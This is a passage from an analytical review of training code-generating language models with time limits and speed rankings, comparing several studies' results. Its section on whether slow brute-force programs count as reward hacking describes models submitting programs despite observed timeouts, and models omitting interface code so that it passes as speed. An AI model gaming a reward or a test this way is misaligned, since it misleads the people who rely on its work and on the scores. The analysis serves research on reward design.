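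Dropping long inputs also removes some tests that catch wrong answers. That should make the loose models less correct, but on hard problems they gave fewer wrong answers than the strict models. The missing correctness checks therefore can't explain the trade-off and may even have made it look smaller.

The sweep changes which tests count and keeps the time limit fixed. A program that needs 16 seconds on 10,000 numbers passes under R_4 because tests with lists that long don't count, and it would pass under R_5 if the limit were 20 seconds. The two changes affect other programs differently. A longer limit would also help efficient code on a slow machine, while dropping large inputs doesn't help a program that is slow on small ones. The results therefore don't show what happens when engineers change the time limit itself, which other experiments varied directly.

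### Is a slow program reward hacking?

Zheng and colleagues describe the slow programs as a controlled case of reward hacking. A simpler reading is that the loose reward went to programs that work on small inputs, and the models learned to write such programs.

The best argument for calling it hacking is that the models were given the task's requirements as well as a reward. A published prompt from the tool-use training states the time limit (two seconds), the memory limit and the largest permitted input. A brute-force program that can't handle that input within those limits fails the task as written, even if it earns full reward. The gap between the task and the reward also had more effect as training went on, as one would expect if the models were adapting to it.

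The palindrome example seems to support this view too. The loose model timed its program on a 100,000-digit case, and the run hit a 60-second cutoff, which was direct evidence that the program was too slow. The model noted the timeout but submitted the program anyway, with three of its six tool calls unused.

But the strict model behaved similarly on the falling-bars problem, submitting a program after identifying that its output was wrong on the example in the problem statement. Neither reward penalizes a bad program more than no program, so a model that can't find a better solution has no incentive to withhold a bad one. Submitting a program despite a failed check is therefore weak evidence that the model was exploiting missing tests.

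The slow programs also differ from the usual examples of reward hacking. The empty programs and copied answers in the experiments by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues earned credit without solving any part of the problem. A correct brute-force program solves every case given enough time and memory. It doesn't interfere with the tests or require advance knowledge of which ones the judge will run.

The measured solve rates also fit the simpler reading. If the loose models were giving up real success for easy reward, they should solve clearly fewer problems on the full tests, but on hard problems they didn't. On many problems where the loose model's program was too slow, the strict model's program was wrong, so the slow program had not replaced an efficient one that the same amount of training would have produced. LiveCodeBench's tests are weak and may hide some of the loss, which limits this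 argument.

The two readings also lead to different predictions. If a loosely trained model can write the efficient algorithm but has learned that it doesn't need to, a prompt that stresses speed, or a report that its program timed out, should close much of the efficiency gap with the strictly trained model. If it never learned to find such algorithms, these prompts should help little. An experiment could give the same prompt to the loosely and strictly trained models and count how many efficient algorithms each writes, using tests that reach the stated bounds. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence supports calling the loose reward a poor specification of the task, but it doesn't show that the models learned to exploit it.

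## What models learn when the time limit is tightened or loosened

Whereas Zheng and colleagues varied the tests, Chambon and colleagues varied the time limit in part of their study. They trained the models on DMC-Optim, whose added tests include large inputs, and evaluated them with the p-score.

Each main run lasted 10,000 updates, or about 30 passes over the training problems, with 16 programs per problem. The execution service caps each program at 1 GB of memory and 10 seconds per test, which is the loosest time limit in these experiments. Most rewards were binary. A program earned full reward only if it was correct and met the speed condition.

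Small score differences between runs mean little. Chambon and colleagues launched the same recipes repeatedly and estimated a 95% margin of ±1.4 points on p100 and p50 for a single 7B run, and ±1.1 on p30. Two single runs therefore have to differ by about 2.0 points on p100 or p50, or 1.6 on p30, for the difference to be convincing. Many published scores are averages over several runs, so smaller differences between them can be convincing.

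### What correctness training does to speed

After ordinary correctness training, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 43.5% on p100 and 18.0% on p50, and the 32B version showed a similar gap. Between updates 1,000 and 10,000, the 32B model's p100 score rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, while its p50 score fell from 22.2% to 21.1% and its p30 score fell from 10.7% to 9.4%.

The two declines may be noise. But the model gained almost six points in correctness without writing more fast programs, so the share of its correct programs that ranked in the fastest half fell from 45% to 39%. Chambon and colleagues suggest that the model may even have forgotten efficient solutions that it used to write occasionally.

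The model learned both. When the reward also required a program to rank in the fastest 30% of human solutions, p100 rose from 46.1% to 55.7% over the same period, and p50 rose from 23.4% to 39.6%.

### A longer limit changed little

One experiment raised the time limit to 10 seconds for models trained on the original and added correctness tests, but not on the large optimization tests. The results tables don't give the ordinary limit, which was shorter. Each cell in the table gives the score in percent under the ordinary limit, then under the 10-second limit.

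| Model | p100 | p50 | p30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.7 / 46.4 | 19.8 / 19.8 | 8.7 / 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 56.4 / 59.4 | 24.6 / 26.5 | 11.3 / 12.7 |
| CWM 32B | 71.5 / 71.1 | 35.5 / 34.2 | 17.6 / 15.7 |

The 7B model didn't change. On every measure, Qwen 2.5 32B improved while CWM 32B got slightly worse. Only Qwen 2.5 32B's three-point gain in correctness would clearly exceed the noise threshold for the 7B model, and the published noise margins don't cover Qwen 2.5 32B. The gain could come from fewer false timeouts, but then it is unclear why the other two models didn't benefit.

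A small effect is unsurprising, because human solutions averaged more than a second on only 1.5% of the correctness tests, so few runs were long enough for the change to matter. The result therefore doesn't show that long limits are harmless when the tests are large.

### A shorter limit on large tests

The effect of the limit is much clearer with the large optimization tests. The baseline in the next table allowed 10 seconds for these tests, and two other runs of the 7B model allowed less.

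| Limit on the large tests | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| 2 s | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 s | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% | 5.5% |

Cutting the limit from 10 seconds to 2 made little difference. Cutting it to half a second raised p50 by another 7.3 points, far more than noise would explain, without reducing correctness. The share of correct programs in the fastest half rose from 44% to 62%. The tolerance for timeouts under these limits is also adjustable, so the runs may differ in more than the time limit.

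Human running times help explain why the last step mattered so much. A program as fast as the average human solution exceeds a 2-second limit on 1% to 5% of the large tests. It exceeds a half-second limit on more than 10% of them, because the 90th percentile of human times is 0.74 seconds. In 39% of the training problems, human solutions average more than half a second on at least a tenth of the large tests.

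Half a second is therefore too short by a contest's standards, because it stops many correct human programs that use good algorithms. It still worked as a training limit because the model could find programs that met it. The correctness score ignores timeouts on the large tests, so that score would have fallen only if the model had started to write more wrong programs. A training limit can cause false timeouts without doing harm, as long as some programs in the rollout group can meet it.

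The effect of the short limit also depended on large inputs. In another run, Chambon and colleagues dropped every optimization test with more than 100,000 characters and kept a half-second limit, with a tolerance of 10%. The model scored 21.2% on p50, about the same as with a 10-second limit on all the tests. With a cap of ten million characters, which should remove very few tests, it scored 28.6%. This is stronger evidence that a length cap can cancel the effect of a strict limit than the earlier comparison at 5,000 updates.

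A fixed limit can also be too short. Chambon and colleagues call a limit of 0.1 seconds degenerate. Human solutions take about that long on half of the large tests. The researchers also found a fixed delay of about 0.05 seconds in the execution service, which would use up half of the limit.

### Limits taken from human solutions

A fixed limit is loose on an easy test and strict on a demanding one. Chambon and colleagues tried two ways of giving every test its own limit, based on the running times of human solutions. A relative limit uses a percentile of the human times on that test:

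λ_t = the τ-th percentile of all human times on test t

A ranked limit starts by picking out the best human solutions overall. It ranks the solutions by speed on each test, averages each solution's ranks, and keeps the best τ percent. The limit for a test is then the slowest time among those solutions:

λ_t = max of d_t,h over the best τ percent of human solutions h

where d_t,h is the time of solution h on test t. The two rules look similar, but the relative limit is much harder to meet. Suppose there are four human solutions and three tests, and τ is 50. Times are in seconds.

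| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Solution B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Solution C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Solution D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Relative limit | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | |
| Ranked limit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

The ranked limit is set so that the best half of the human solutions, A and B, are at or below it on every test. The relative limit requires a program to be fast compared with the human solutions on each test separately, and all four solutions in the example, including A, the best, time out on at least one test.

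The next table shows the results of training the 7B model with these limits. The last two rows are reference runs that use other rules.

| Speed condition | Updates | p100 | p50 | p30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked limit, best 80% | 10,000 | 45.0% | 29.3% | 17.7% |
| Ranked limit, best 50% | 10,000 | 45.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| Ranked limit, best 20% | 10,000 | 39.2% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Relative limit, fastest 80% | 5,000 | 35.1% | 21.4% | 12.2% |
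| Relative limit, fastest 50% | 5,000 | 35.5% | 21.5% | 12.6% |
| Relative limit, fastest 30% | 5,000 | 31.0% | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Large tests over 2 s dropped | 5,000 | 42.9% | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Ranking in the fastest 30% | 5,000 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 16.1% |

The loosest ranked limit did about as well as the fixed half-second limit on speed and lost perhaps two points of correctness. The strictest lost almost eight points compared with the 10-second baseline. The middle version's p50 score is lower than both the looser and stricter versions' scores, by more than noise would explain. If the three runs used different tolerances for timeouts, that might account for the difference.

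All three relative limits hurt correctness badly. At 5,000 updates, their p100 scores were between 31.0% and 35.5%, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for the reference runs. They didn't make up for this in speed, since ranking in the fastest 30% gave higher scores on every measure.

Chambon and colleagues stopped the relative runs halfway because too many rollout groups had identical rewards and training had become too slow. If a stricter limit cuts each program's chance of success from 10% to 2%, the share of 16-program groups in which every program fails rises from 19% to 72%. Even with workable speed rewards, 40% to 50% of groups could be uninformative at the start of a 7B run.

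This directly explains the slow training but not the lower scores, because the table compares runs after the same number of updates. The scores were probably lower because the remaining groups came mostly from problems on which the model already wrote some very fast programs, so it had less practice on problems where it was still learning to get the right answer. On the remaining problems, the update also pushed the model away from correct programs that narrowly missed a limit.

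Timing noise probably made this worse. On short tests, the run times of human solutions are so close together that a small delay can push a program past a relative limit, which doesn't happen with a fixed limit of half a second.

A stricter condition can increase or reduce the share of training batches that are skipped, depending on the model. Ordinary correctness training on Qwen 2.5 7B skipped 25% of batches because they contained no useful comparison. Adding the large tests raised this to 28%, and requiring a top-30% ranking raised it to 32%. On CWM 32B, the same change to a top-30% ranking reduced the skipped share by about a tenth. That model solves many problems every time, so under a correctness reward every program in a group passes and there is nothing to compare. If each program is correct with probability 99%, all 16 in a group pass 85% of the time. If only half of the correct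 programs are fast enough, all 16 almost never pass, so easy problems become useful for training again.

### A limit compared with a speed ranking

The best speed scores came from ranking programs after they had run. This rule ranks a program's time against the human times on each test, then averages the ranks. A correct program gets full reward if its average is within the fastest 30%, and the failure value otherwise. Because the ranks are averaged, a program can make up for a slow test with a fast one, which a relative limit doesn't allow.

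With this reward, the 7B model scored 31.3% on p50, 19.1% on p30 and 46.2% on p100. With the fixed half-second limit, it scored 29.4%, 17.5% and 47.3%. Compared with the 10-second limit on the same tests, the ranking reward raised the p50 score by 10.7 points and the half-second limit raised it by 8.8, about four fifths as much. The 1.9-point difference between them is close to the noise threshold.

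The p-score is a ranking against human solutions, so it may favour models trained with such a ranking. Chambon and colleagues also scored the models under 60 other combinations of tests, time limits and rankings. The model trained with the half-second limit came within one point of the best model on 54 of the 60, and the model trained to rank in the fastest 30% did so on 52.

Among the larger models, the ranking clearly beat a ranked limit based on the best 80% of human solutions on Qwen 2.5 32B, scoring 39.6% on p50 against 35.4%. On CWM 32B the two were close, at 50.4% and 49.7%. The comparison across model sizes leaves out the fixed half-second limit, so it is unclear whether the result for that limit holds for larger models.

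The fixed limit needs no human solutions, and it lets the judge stop slow programs early. But it has to be tuned. Half a second was the best of the values tried on this dataset, for Python programs on these machines, and two seconds had almost no effect. A ranking adapts to each problem without this tuning.

The top-30% rule also doesn't need very exact reference times. Chambon and colleagues trained eight 7B models with this rule but corrected the stored human times differently for each. A stored time of one second became between 0.65 and 0.77 seconds, depending on the correction. The models' correctness varied by only 1.9 points, about as much as it would across repeated runs of one recipe.

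*Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation*, an abstract for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, reports a similar gain from a binary reward for ranking near the top, which raised the speed-conditioned score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 18.1% to 27.7%. The model, method and starting score are so similar that the abstract appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

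### Why speed should count only for correct programs

A speed reward also has to depend on correctness. If half the reward is for correctness and half for speed, a fast program that prints the wrong answer earns as much as a correct slow one. When Chambon and colleagues summed the two rewards for the 7B model, p100 fell from 46.2% to 35.8% and p50 from 31.3% to 25.4%. When they rewarded speed alone, every score fell to zero. CWM 32B lost only about two points of correctness with the summed rewards, perhaps because a stronger model gains less from sacrificing correctness.

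Making the reward more precise didn't help either. One version gave correct programs a higher reward the faster they ran. On the large tests, it scored 21.7% on p50, barely above the 20.6% from correctness training on the same tests, and p100 fell from 46.9% to 43.1%. Simple thresholds generally beat finely graded speed rewards, as the gate on timeouts did, and an ordinary time limit is also a threshold.

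### Improving an existing program

In all of these experiments, the model has to choose an algorithm before it sees any running time. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to improve an existing program. The prompt contains the problem, the current program, and that program's measured running time, memory use or a combination of both. The model writes a new version, a sandbox measures it, and the better of the two versions goes into the next round.

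The reward has no speed threshold. It is a weighted sum of three parts, for using the required format, for correctness and for efficiency. The correctness part is 1 for repairing a faulty program, 0.5 for keeping a correct one correct, −0.5 for leaving a faulty one faulty and −1 for breaking a correct one. For running time, the efficiency part is

tanh((t_in − t_out) / t_in)

where t_in and t_out are the times of the old and new programs, each capped at an upper limit. Halving the time earns tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, whether the program goes from ten seconds to five or from 0.2 seconds to 0.1.

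The model was Qwen 2.5 3B, trained with GRPO. On 300 test problems, its solve rate rose from 47% to 62% over repeated rounds of improvement. After ten rounds its score for running time was 45.2%, meaning that its programs matched or beat that share of human solutions on average. A version that had only learned from examples of slow and fast code reached 26.8%. (The paper's introduction gives 45% for the combined measure of time and memory, but the results table has 39.0%.)

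The measurements in the prompt helped. When Du and colleagues removed them, the solve rate after four rounds fell from 57.0% to 52.5% and the running-time score from 40.8% to 34.2%.

The trained model beat every human solution on 8.0% of problems, up from 0.7% for the original model. But it was also slower than every human solution on 7.3%, up from 0.3%. Part of this second increase comes from solving more problems, though the share also grew among solved problems, from about 1% to 12%. This is plausibly because the reward is based on improvement over the previous program, so a very slow program earns a good reward if the one before it was even slower or didn't work. A time limit would at least have set a minimum standard for speed.

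Adding correctness and speed together could also favour wrong programs here. Suppose all parts of the reward have equal weight and the old program is correct. A new program that instantly prints a wrong answer gets −1 for correctness and up to 0.76 for efficiency, a total of up to −0.24 before the format reward. A correct program that takes twice as long as the old one gets 0.5 for correctness and −0.76 for efficiency, a total of −0.26. This assumes that the sandbox records the wrong program's actual running time. The solve rate still rose, and the loop limits the damage because it can go back to the old program when a revision is worse.

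The two studies start from different models and tasks, and neither tests the other's reward under its own conditions, so their results on additive rewards don't contradict each other.

### Better algorithms or faster input reading?

A program can move up a speed ranking without a better algorithm. Suppose a Python program takes 0.20 seconds to read a list and 0.05 seconds to sort it. Reading the list all at once instead of line by line might cut the total from 0.25 seconds to 0.10. Both versions sort the list the same way and meet a half-second limit, but the second may rank far higher.

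Chambon and colleagues compared CWM 32B trained for speed with a ranking reward against the same model trained only for correctness. For each of the 302 test problems, they took each model's fastest correct program out of 20. After they removed ties and problems that one or both models had failed, 224 pairs were left, and the model trained for speed was faster in 200 of them.

A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, then judged each pair ten times, saying which program was faster and why, without knowing which model had written which. A pair counted only if the judge picked the faster program at least three times, which left 174 pairs. The table shows the main reasons the model trained for speed won, as a share of those pairs.

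| Main reason for the faster time | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | 47% |
| Constant-factor savings, such as tighter loops or stopping early | 34% |
| Improved version of the same algorithm | 6% |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% |
| Better data structure | 2% |
| Different algorithm | 1% |

About four fifths of the pairs were wins through input handling and small savings. In a separate question, the judge also said whether the faster program had a better order of growth. This was the case for the speed-trained model in 13% of pairs, or about 23 programs. The fastest human solutions achieved it against the same correctness-trained model in 22% of pairs. (An abstract that Chambon and colleagues published on Meta's website gives 14% and 28% instead.)

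The fastest human solution beat the model's solution in 153 of 227 pairs. The human solution won with a better order of growth in 16% of the classified pairs, and the model's solution did so in 7%. The model improved on the correctness-trained model's order of growth more often on hard problems, where it did so in 25% of pairs.

These labels are uncertain. The judge identified the faster program only 68% of the time, and the 50 pairs it couldn't classify may include more of the subtle algorithmic changes, since faster input reading is easy to spot. When the researchers checked the classified pairs by hand, the judge was right about the order of growth in 94.8% of cases. At that rate, about nine of the 174 pairs would be wrong, which is a lot compared with the 23 reported improvements.

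Comparing only the fastest of each model's 20 programs also hides some of the change. If the correctness-trained model finds the efficient algorithm once in 20 attempts and the speed-trained model finds it every time, the comparison shows no algorithmic gain. But someone who uses a model's first answer would get the efficient algorithm far more often from the speed-trained model.

The study analysed a model trained with a ranking, so it doesn't show what models learn from a plain time limit. A limit may encourage better algorithms relatively more, because a program that already passes earns no extra reward for running a tenth of a second faster. But the half-second limit is so short for many of these tests that reading input faster could also determine whether a program passes. Running the same comparison on the model trained with that limit would help settle this.

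The models also learned to omit code that some test software needs to call the program. They tended to leave out class wrappers and unused parts of an interface, which take a little time to run, and these omissions look the same as efficiency in a ranking. Chambon and colleagues had to run LiveCodeBench with plain input and output instead.

### Speed and correctness on LiveCodeBench

Chambon and colleagues used LiveCodeBench to test whether the gains carry over to other problems. Timeouts on its short tests are not very informative, so they compared the running times of each model's median correct program, leaving out draws. The table gives the results for CWM 32B. The baseline is the version trained only for correctness on the original tests.

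| Training | All problems solved | Hard problems solved | Faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 56.4% | 29.8% | – |
| More correctness tests | 55.3% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| The same, with a 10 s limit | 54.7% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Large tests added | 55.2% | 26.9% | 69.3% |
| Ranked limit, best 80% | 53.2% | 24.6% | 78.5% |
| Ranking in the fastest 30% | 53.9% | 25.8% | 82.9% |

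Much of the 82.9% win rate came from better tests, which alone gave about 70% without any reward for speed beyond the usual time limit. The speed conditions added roughly 10 points. The gap is smaller when each model is judged by its fastest program instead of its median one, with win rates of 66.3% for the ranking and 62.1% for more correctness tests. Speed training seems to have sped up typical programs more than the best ones.

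Much of the loss in correctness also appeared before any speed condition was added. On hard problems, the solve rate fell by 2.9 points when training included the large tests, and by 4.0 points with the ranking. It fell by about two points on medium problems and did not fall on easy ones. Chambon and colleagues estimate that scores on a benchmark of this size have a margin of error of about four points from the choice of test problems alone, so none of these losses is certain on its own.

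The concentration on hard problems matches the trade-off that Zheng and colleagues found, and it fits the scores with more attempts. With ten attempts per problem, the baseline and the model trained to rank in the fastest 50% both solved 66.3%, while the model trained to rank in the fastest 30% solved 65.6%. The speed-trained models could still solve nearly as many problems as the baseline, but they needed more attempts on the hard ones.

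Chambon and colleagues scored correctness here without a time limit, which favours slow programs. They expect the models trained for speed to do better on a version of LiveCodeBench with larger inputs and time limits like those in contests, but they didn't build one.
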